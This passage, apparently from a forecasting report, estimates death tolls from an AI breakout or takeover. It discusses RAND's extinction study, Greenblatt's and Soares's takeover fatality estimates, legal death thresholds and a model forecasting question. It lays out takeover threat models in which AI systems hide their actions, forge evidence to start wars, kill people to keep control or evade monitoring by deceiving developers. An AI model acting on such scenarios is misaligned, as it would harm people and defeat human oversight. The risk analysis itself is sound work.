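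*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that most studies find the Earth would cool substantially if a large amount of soot reached the upper atmosphere. The studies differ on whether that much would get there. Ross points out that since the 1980s, university and civilian scientists have warned of disaster while scientists at weapons laboratories have expressed doubt. Both sides may have political reasons for their views, but those reasons don't settle how high smoke would rise from a burning city. The National Academies did not decide between them and gave no death toll. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

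This dispute hardly affects the chance that a nuclear war would kill a million people, because the explosions alone would do so, but it greatly affects the expected toll. A war between India and Pakistan would kill about 27 million people without a famine, and could kill ten times as many with the famine shown in the table.

A small share of the deaths would come much later. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Nobody would notice so few deaths during a famine, and a forecast with a short time window would miss them.

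### Deaths from trying to stop the AI

Governments could also kill many people without a war by trying to stop the system. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, players wanted to counterattack once they knew that AI agents were responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They said they didn't know how their emergency measures would affect the public, and asked for estimates of the effects.

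In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper published the following month, Vermeer (2025) considered two of the most drastic measures. He concluded that shutting down the internet worldwide would severely disrupt essential functions. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and critical infrastructure controls all rely on it. The harm would depend on which services failed and for how long. Vermeer also doubts that a shutdown would fully work, so people could suffer this harm and still not be rid of the AI system.

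Vermeer does not estimate how many people would die, but a forecaster can calculate how much a shutdown would have to raise the world's death rate to kill a million people. The following figures assume that about 60 million people die in a normal year.

| Length of worldwide shutdown | Normal number of deaths | Increase needed for a million more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.2 million | 87% |
| 1 month | 5 million | 20% |
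| 3 months | 15 million | 7% |
| 1 year | 60 million | 1.7% |

For almost six months after Hurricane Maria, deaths in Puerto Rico were about 22% higher than expected, but people had also lost electricity and water, not only communications. An internet shutdown that left the power on would probably be much less deadly, so a week without the internet is very unlikely to kill a million people. Over a year, however, even a small increase in the death rate would be enough to reach a million, and Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause supply chains to collapse.

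The other measure, detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth, would be far more dangerous. The electromagnetic pulses could damage power grids over wide areas, though the explosions would not burn cities. Witnesses told Congress, on very weak evidence, that such an event could kill nine in ten Americans. Even at the death rate after Hurricane Maria, a worldwide power failure would kill a million people within a month.

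The detonations would also risk nuclear retaliation. A worldwide effect would probably require hundreds of them, and Vermeer writes that without credible warning to other governments they would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Other nuclear powers would have to decide within minutes whether to believe that the target was a computer program. If they retaliated, an attempt to stop an AI system that had killed 26 people could cause deaths on the scale shown in the nuclear war table.

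Vermeer thinks the conditions that would justify such an attack are extremely unlikely. The damage to the AI system would have to outweigh the damage to people's ability to survive and fight back, and a system with protected machines or backup copies might recover before people did. Governments that understood this would presumably choose something milder, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres. But the players in RAND's exercise had two hours and little information, and a real government might not have much more time or information than they did.

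### How often wars kill a million people

Major wars also happen without AI, so a forecaster needs to know how common they are. In October 2024, Samotsvety gave a 23% chance that war would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Its forecasters used two historical rates as starting points.

The simpler one counts the two world wars as two events in a century. At a rate of 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is

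1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%

The other looks in data from 1400 to 2000 for years when war killed at least as large a share of humanity as a million deaths would be today. When the current year is below that level, the chance that at least one of the next ten years reaches it is 21.5%. That is about 2.4% a year, or one such war every 42 years.

A million deaths in one year is a high threshold for a war. The forecasters estimated that the war in Ukraine killed about 200,000 people over two years, and that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed about 800,000 in 100 days. A war that killed 300,000 people a year for four years would also fall short, despite killing 1.2 million in total. Wars that kill a million people in total must therefore be more common than wars that kill a million in a single year.

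The group forecast a 12% chance over the same ten years of a third world war with more than a million deaths in a year. Its more detailed list of answers averages 15%, apparently because it leaves out one forecaster who said 5%. Another forecaster started from Metaculus predictions of a 10% chance of war between the United States and China by 2035, and about the same chance of war between Russia and NATO. This forecaster thought that perhaps half of such wars would kill at least 10 million people. That gives roughly 10% (0.5 × 20%), assuming the two wars would not both happen.

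One member of the group expected AI to make war much more likely. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a war with a million deaths at about 60% if it did and 25% if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.39

The reason given was that superintelligence would destabilise relations between countries, which could happen even if every AI system stayed under control. A war that started this way might begin shortly before or after an AI system escaped control without being caused by the escape.

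### Whether to count deaths that leaders choose

Forecasters have to decide whether to count the victims of a war or a deliberate blackout in the AI system's toll, and published forecasts handle this differently. Manifold's "rogue AI" question excludes deaths from human decisions such as war, while one Samotsvety forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI category.

There are good reasons to leave these deaths out. Leaders can refuse to attack, so a forecast that includes their choices is partly a forecast about politics. Counting them may also make a successful response look like a disaster, since a power cut that kills a million people adds to the AI system's toll even if it saves many more.

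On the other hand, a system without weapons could do most of its damage by influencing people. If it forged evidence that led two countries to fight, a rule that excluded deaths resulting from human decisions would count none of the deaths in that war. The rule would also be hard to apply when leaders acted on a mixture of true and false information.

The choice can change a forecast more than any of the evidence about AI. Suppose that in the ten years after a breakout, there is a 4% chance that the system's own actions kill a million people and a 2% chance that a deliberate shutdown does. Suppose the breakout also raises the chance of a war that kills a million from Samotsvety's 23% to 26%. One of the three added percentage points comes from blaming the wrong country, as in the earlier example, and two come from other disputes over the breakout. All the numbers except the 23% are invented,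 and for simplicity the routes do not overlap.

| Rule | System's own actions | Deliberate shutdown | War | Chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only what the system does itself | 4% | – | – | 4% |
| Also count human decisions that the breakout causes | 4% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Count every death from these causes after the breakout | 4% | 2% | 26% | 32% |

The last rule suits a long window poorly because most of its total comes from wars that would have happened anyway. The middle rule captures what a count of excess deaths is meant to measure. A forecaster who uses it should still publish the 4% separately, because better diplomacy could reduce the other five percentage points without making AI systems safer.

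The middle rule is easy to apply in a forecast but much harder after a war. Demographers could estimate how many people had died, as they did for COVID-19 and Hurricane Maria. But they would be comparing the toll with the deaths expected in peacetime, so they could not tell whether the same countries would have gone to war without the breakout.

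## If AI takes over completely: estimates from few deaths to extinction

After a takeover, AI systems would hold decisive power, whereas a war or a blackout after a breakout would still leave people in charge of their countries. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a takeover in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said that anyone who tried to stop the systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

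An AI system can be impossible to shut down but still too weak to take over. A takeover would not necessarily kill people, and estimates of the death toll range from hardly anyone to everyone.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three RAND researchers (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a global catastrophe with survivors as extinction.

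They examined three technologies. Nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI system fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably get close to 100%, but the system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

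The last technology was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to get this much gas made and released without international monitors stopping it.

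Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that goal, control the relevant physical systems, be able to win human help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep going without people. He concludes that causing extinction would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident. But he does not rule it out, because he thinks somebody could plausibly build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

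These doubts about extinction do not apply to a million deaths. The disease that kills 99.99% of people would not cause extinction, but its toll would be about 8,200 times the threshold. Killing a million people also takes fewer abilities than causing extinction. The system would not need extinction as a goal, and it could still rely on human workers, because losing one person in 8,200 would leave enough people to run the power stations.

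### What a system could do once it was in control

Critics of the RAND study object that a system already in control would not need any particular weapon. It could order some people to kill others, for example, and take as long as it liked. It also would not have to kill many people to gain control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered soon after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940.

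The objection is a good reason not to treat RAND's findings as reassurance about life after a takeover. A system that had taken over would already have much of what Vermeer says it would need. But unlimited time would not give it a motive to kill everyone, so the argument shows that extinction would be possible, not that it would be likely. Time also matters less in a forecast with an end date, since a ten-year toll excludes any later deaths.

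The Dutch example also shows how a takeover that begins with few deaths could still have an enormous toll after the surrender. The deaths in Rotterdam were 0.013% of the Dutch population, equivalent to about 1.05 million people worldwide. During the occupation that followed, the Nazis murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, or 1.1% of the population, equivalent to about 90 million people worldwide.

### Three causes of death

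In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the death toll if AI systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about half of the people now alive to die on average, and he gives extinction a 25% chance. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
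|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| The struggle for power, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| Deliberate killing for its own sake | 4% | No figure |
| All causes | 25% | 50% |

The 50% comes from adding the cases with and without survivors. If some people survive, Greenblatt expects about 35% to die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

His definitions are unusual. He counts extinction if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and he counts people as dead if they are made extremely different without their consent.

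A system pursuing energy and materials might expand industry so much that it boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere, killing people as a side effect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a slower version in which robots take over almost all paid work and people lose their political power. Covering farmland with solar panels for machines becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident applies to the three technologies his team studied, and this scenario needs none of them.

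A system might kill people to improve its chance of gaining or keeping control. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker systems would probably kill a larger share, because they would have more to fear from survivors, so a system's weakness is reassuring only if it is too weak to fight at all. Failed attempts could also kill many people. A system might hold back at first, however, because early killings would provoke a stronger response and it might need human allies for a while.

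Greenblatt also points out that the leaders of human coups often avoid bloodshed. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that those leaders need people to rule over and an AI system would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need few citizens. Another reader replied that such rulers still fear sanctions. The comparison with coups seems reasonable if the AI system depends on human workers, but weak if it has its own robots.

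Killing people for its own sake contributes least to the risk. People feature heavily in AI training data, so a system might develop preferences about them that it could satisfy only by killing or drastically altering them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths.

### Whether a system would bother to spare people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a higher toll. Their online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls everyone's death "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, though not certain.

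*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that a system completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things. It could also use the sun's energy, and taking it would freeze the Earth. Finally, people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, so killing them would remove a threat. Survival therefore depends on the system caring about people, and Soares thinks making it care even slightly is almost as hard as getting all its values right.

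Christiano replied in the comments that he put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover closer to 50% than 99%. He argued mainly that a system would give up very little by sparing people. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space by about a month, losing it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people happily spend more than that on causes they barely care about. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh the resources at stake.

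Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends on the same argument. He gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own values or because some other powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The systems might be impatient, for example, or locked in a race with one another, or might simply never get round to it. The chance that people are spared is then

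0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He raises this to about 75%, because the motive might be strong and some systems might not want to expand quickly.

One reader put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. If the same calculation uses 12.5%, the chance that people are spared falls from 68% to 10%. Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares could therefore come from this one probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

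Another reader doubted that a system that cared slightly would make even a small sacrifice. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a system might care a little about the Earth and still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources however rich one becomes, and that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This is true of people, but the dispute is over whether AI systems would resemble them in this respect.

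Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares thinks it is moderately likely that a system would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects such a system to build an optimised imitation of humanity, and he counts that as killing us.

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is a more likely cause of extinction than indifference to people. A few days' head start would hardly matter to AI systems as a group, but it might decide a war between two of them, and they could then be unwilling to accept the delay of sparing people.

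Greenblatt has changed his estimates repeatedly. In the discussion of Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. He then published the 25% estimate for extinction in his own post.

### A death toll with two peaks

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that superintelligence will probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. Levin gives a 63% chance that it kills under 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo.

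One of his reasons is that people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, people would resist desperately, and either they would win early or the system would exterminate them to end the threat. Another is that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. He also compares the problem to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

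The comparison with aircraft is weak because a plane's passengers are all in the same crash, whereas people live all over the planet, which is why RAND expected survivors. The argument about resistance is stronger, but it assumes that the losing side can't surrender. A system that could disarm the remaining people with little effort might have no reason to kill them.

Levin also says that about 89% of people would die on average in a takeover. This matches his other figures only if takeovers are the 37% of cases with more than 1% killed. If the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, then

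(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

The lower peak therefore consists mainly of futures in which AI does not take over. Both peaks matter for a forecast that starts from a breakout, because only some breakouts would lead to a takeover.

But one million deaths falls within the lower peak, not in the gap between the peaks. One per cent of humanity is about 82 million people, so COVID-19 and Russia's economic collapse would belong there too. Levin's figures imply at least a 37% chance of a million deaths. They don't show how the other 63% is distributed, so we can't tell how much higher the chance is.

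The next table uses invented numbers to compare three possible shapes for the probability distribution of deaths. Two have the same upper peak, but one has a lower peak close to zero deaths, while the other's lower peak includes deaths from wars, epidemics and blackouts. The third has no peaks, and its probability falls by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in deaths.

| Deaths, at least | Lower peak near zero | Wide lower peak | No peaks |
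|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 70% | 86% |
| 1 million | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 100 million | 37% | 37% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 34% | 34% | 11% |

If the lower peak is near zero, the exact cutoff hardly matters. Raising it from one million to 100 million deaths lowers the probability by one percentage point, and disputes about how to count the dead would rarely change the answer. But nearly every case above the cutoff would involve billions of deaths, so a forecast of a million deaths would in effect be a forecast of takeover. It would provide almost no information about disasters that kill a few million people. People also couldn't rely on a disaster with a million deaths as a warning, because one would probably never happen before the final catastrophe.

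If the lower peak is wide, a cutoff of one million deaths captures 13 percentage points more of the disasters than a cutoff of 100 million. A wide lower peak seems more realistic for a breakout, because a failed takeover attempt, a mistaken war or a long blackout could each kill millions of people without killing most of humanity. Some disasters may also fall in the gap between the peaks. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan, for example, would kill more than 3% of the world's population if it caused the famine that some researchers predict.

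A count of excess deaths could also miss a million killings if the system saved enough lives. Levin notes that a superintelligence would save lives as well as take them. If it killed five million people in a year but prevented 20 million of the roughly 60 million deaths that normally occur, total deaths would fall by 15 million, and the count of excess deaths would be negative.

### How much depends on the chance of takeover

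The dispute between Greenblatt and Soares matters less for the probability of a million deaths than for the probability of extinction. If takeovers kill about half of humanity on average, at least about half of them must kill a million people or more, because no takeover can kill more than everyone. The table adds up the cases with and without a takeover, as the earlier sum did for pathways. It assumes, purely for illustration, that a breakout without a takeover has a 7% chance of killing a million people.

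| Chance that a breakout leads to takeover | If 51% of takeovers kill a million | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 20% | 16% | 26% |
| 60% | 33% | 63% |

Raising the chance that a takeover causes mass death from the lowest figure consistent with Greenblatt's average to 100% at most nearly doubles the result, while raising the chance of takeover from 5% to 60% more than triples it.

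Recent statements about that chance are personal judgements. Christiano told his Toronto audience there was a high risk of takeover within three years, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable.

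Paul Christiano, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

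Combining the 10% with his 2023 view that about half of takeovers would kill billions gives a 5% chance of a takeover that begins within a year and kills billions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. The panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the mathematical results, but this new evidence may not explain the whole difference between the estimates.

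Other prominent estimates concern different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without any deaths. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, says that giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess", and Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction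 by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks.

To get the chance of takeover after a breakout from these figures, a forecaster would have to subtract the chance of takeover without an escape and divide the rest by the chance of a breakout, as with Manifold's "rogue" price. A system could take over without escaping if people gave it enough authority while it still ran on its developer's computers.

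## Why one million: death thresholds in laws, company rules and research

Forecasters often use one million deaths as the cutoff for an AI disaster. Lawmakers and AI companies have chosen much lower numbers, and researchers who study global catastrophes have suggested a higher one. The numbers differ largely because they were chosen for different purposes.

### The cutoffs in use

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack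 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 mainly determines which risks a company must assess and write about. The law does not specify how likely a disaster must be before the company has to act. A separate rule requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and a loss of control counts as one if it causes even a single death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so a similar incident would have to qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring.

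New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold than California's law. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave it as 100 deaths or $1 billion, compared with California's 50 deaths. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), now uses California's definition almost word for word, with "more than fifty people" killed or seriously injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident.

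OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which abilities of its models need special safeguards. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention. It tracks an ability closely only if the harm is also plausible, measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The ability most relevant to a breakout is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. The April 2025 version put this only on a secondary list for further research.

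In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the document's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also uses the lower legal number in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. That framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

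Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, saw no need for a precise cutoff for a global catastrophe. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's website, a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not count as one, while a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would. Many people, including Baum (2009) in a review of the book, have treated the upper figure as the definition. One million deaths falls inside the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left undefined.

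The next table compares these thresholds with two from the 2026 expert surveys. Each threshold has a number of people and an alternative amount of money, and the fourth column divides the money by the number of people.

| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | Deciding which risks companies must assess and disclose |
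| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million | Choosing which abilities need safeguards |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper figure | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million | Defining a field of research |
| MIT study, "catastrophic" level | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 | Rating AI risks |
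| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller disaster | 50 killed | $100 billion | $2 billion | A survey question |

The ratios of money to deaths differ by a factor of up to 20,000. They affect whether a disaster reaches a threshold first through deaths or through money, though nobody meant them as the value of a life. A disaster that killed 10,000 people and cost $150 billion would pass OpenAI's threshold because of the deaths and the MIT study's because of the money. A forecast of how many people die should leave the money out.

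### How well one million works

A good cutoff for a forecast should be measurable, exclude ordinary accidents, and have historical precedents. Crossing it should be likely enough to forecast but rare enough to be informative. Ideally, crossing it would change what governments do.

Whether anyone can measure a million deaths depends on where they happen. About 3 million people die in the United States in a normal year, so a million more would be an obvious rise of a third. Worldwide, about 60 million people die each year, so a million more would be a rise of only 1.7%. Msemburi and colleagues' estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19 had a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 million. A disaster that killed a million people evenly across the world might therefore fall within the margin of error. The margin could be smaller for another event, since part of it came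 from not knowing how badly the pandemic had hit countries without good records. Ten million deaths would be much easier to detect.

Smaller thresholds can also be hard to apply. Investigators can count 50 deaths one by one, but only if they know which deaths to look for. Puerto Rico's official toll from Hurricane Maria stayed at 64 until August 2018, so for most of a year the storm would not have met a 100-death threshold, although it had killed almost 30 times that many people.

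A threshold of one million deaths easily excludes ordinary accidents. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the ten-hour blackout in Spain also killed more than 50. The worst industrial disasters, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, have killed thousands.

The one-million-death threshold works only if the deaths come from a single event. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but almost no crash kills more than a few dozen. Suppose self-driving cars replaced all human drivers and cut road deaths from a million a year to 100,000. Over ten years, they would kill a million people and save nine million. If forecasters were asked only whether AI would kill a million people by a certain date, this would count as a disaster.

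The question also needs a time window, because any steady cause of death reaches a million eventually. A software fault that killed 50 people a day would take about 55 years to kill a million. California's law requires a single incident but sets no time limit. An early draft was broader, covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A breakout can count as one event even if it kills people in thousands of places over several years, as long as all the deaths result from the same escape.

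Disasters that kill at least a million people are also common enough to study. Samotsvety counted four such pandemics in the past century, and both world wars and Russia's economic collapse killed that many too. There are almost no precedents for 100 million deaths and none for human extinction.

Published forecasts suggest that the probability of a million deaths is far enough from 0% and 100% for the question to be informative. Samotsvety gave a 10% chance that AI would kill a million people in one year of the next ten, and a Manifold market put the chance of a million deaths before 2040 at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about a million deaths also had the highest value of information of the 23 it compared. But none of these forecasts is conditional on a breakout. If nearly every breakout killed a million people, or hardly any did, forecasters would learn little from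 the answer.

One million deaths is least useful as a trigger for government action, because governments that waited for it would act far too late. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, when countries had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths, and many governments closed schools and borders that month. The reported toll did not reach a million until late September. After the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody, California sued and OpenAI paused its largest training run.

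A *forecast* of a million deaths can still change decisions beforehand. The Preparedness Framework mentions "millions of deaths" only once, as the possible result of a model that could help an expert create a new biological threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. If a model reaches that level of ability, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Rules triggered by a model's abilities can be expensive for companies to follow even when nobody has died. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing needed.

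One million is a reasonable compromise, and forecasters have used it often enough to allow comparisons, but it isn't the only suitable cutoff. A cutoff of 100,000 would also exclude most accidents and would have more precedents, while ten million would be easier to measure.

### Objections to a fixed number

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticises death thresholds for lacking a clear and rigorous justification. Her main example is the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She asks why the threshold should not be 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and who has the authority to decide. She also warns that a company could argue for a higher threshold so that its system falls into a lower risk class with weaker rules.

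The history of the two state laws supports her. California's draft set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and a later analysis for the California State Assembly gives it as more than 50. New York then halved its threshold to match. The $1 billion alternative stayed the same, so lawmakers halved the number of dead or injured people they treated as equally serious.

Kasirzadeh's point about manipulation is a strong reason not to put one million into a law. In April 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 78% chance to an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths before 2040 and a 25% chance to one with at least a million. At those prices, if some AI disaster kills at least 100 people, there is about a two-thirds chance that none kills a million. A company that had to plan only for million-death disasters could ignore all of those cases. Companies gain much less by moving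 the cutoff in a forecasting question, because the question imposes no duties on anyone. Its threshold needs to be clear, but it can be somewhat arbitrary. Kasirzadeh suggests that international working groups justify thresholds and review them regularly. This makes sense for regulation, but a forecasting question needs to keep the same threshold so that its results can be compared from one survey to the next.

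Another problem with a death threshold is that an AI system could take control of the world without killing many people. Philosophers often define the worst outcomes without counting deaths. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define them by the loss of expected value or the loss of humanity's potential. On either definition, a permanent takeover that killed nobody could be worse than a pandemic that killed ten million people. Even a threshold of one death would miss such a takeover, so it is better to ask a separate question about who holds power.

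A fixed cutoff also treats 999,000 deaths and 1,001,000 deaths as different in kind, although nobody could tell these tolls apart. Suppose demographers' estimates have a standard error of 150,000, meaning that they typically miss the true toll by about that much. An estimate of 999,000 then implies a 49.7% chance that the true toll was at least a million, and an estimate of 1,001,000 implies a 50.3% chance. Settling the question at that probability, instead of at yes or no, gives the two cases almost the same result. An estimate of 1.05 million would settle it at 63%, and one of 1.5 million at almost 100%.

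Smaller disasters can matter as much as larger ones, even to someone who cares only about the total number of deaths. A disaster that kills 10,000 people adds as much to the expected toll as one that kills a million if it is a hundred times as likely. Some people may still take the cutoff to mean that smaller disasters matter little. OpenAI guards against this reading by stating that its safety measures also cover many harms below its threshold. Forecasters could do the same by publishing the chance of a smaller toll next to the chance of a million deaths.

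### One cutoff or several

Asking about several tolls reveals much more about the expected number of deaths. On its own, a 10% chance of at least a million deaths is compatible with an expected toll anywhere from 100,000 to about 820 million. Now suppose forecasters also give a 20% chance of at least 10,000 deaths, 4% for 100 million and 2% for a billion. The lowest possible expected toll assumes that every disaster only just reaches its threshold:

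0.10 × 10,000 + 0.06 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 100,000,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 22 million

The highest assumes that each one almost reaches the next threshold, and that the largest kill everyone:

0.80 × 10,000 + 0.10 × 1,000,000 + 0.06 × 100,000,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.02 × 8,200,000,000 ≈ 190 million

Asking three extra questions narrows the range from a factor of about 8,200 to about nine. It can also reveal careless answers, because the probability of reaching at least a given toll cannot rise as that toll rises.

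The cutoffs in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 50 deaths and a tenth of humanity, are too far apart to show how likely the panel thought a million deaths were. With slow AI progress, the chance of a million deaths by 2050 could be 5% or 26%, depending on which curve a forecaster drew between the two points. Asking the panel about a million deaths would have settled this.

Several cutoffs are also useful when different disasters need different responses. A post published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, distinguishes catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people from those that cause extinction, because views about the long-term future affect which a funder should try hardest to prevent. According to the post, some events don't fit neatly into either category.

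A single cutoff is better when forecasters' time is scarce. Manifold spread its traders over eight markets, and the one on ten million deaths attracted only nine people. One careful estimate may be more useful than eight careless ones. A single number is also easier to compare across groups, and it is all a planner needs if only one decision depends on it. For a breakout, forecasters could sensibly put most of their effort into the one-million cutoff and add quick estimates for 10,000, 100 million and a billion. Closer cutoffs, such as one million and two million, would add little because measurement errors could easily be larger than the gap between them.

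### A model question

*If an uncontrollable AI breakout begins before 1 January 2040, will the first one cause at least one million excess deaths within five years?*

1. **Breakout.** An AI system operates outside human direction in ways its developers and users did not intend, and for at least 30 days in a row nobody has a clear way to regain control. Regaining control later does not cancel the breakout.
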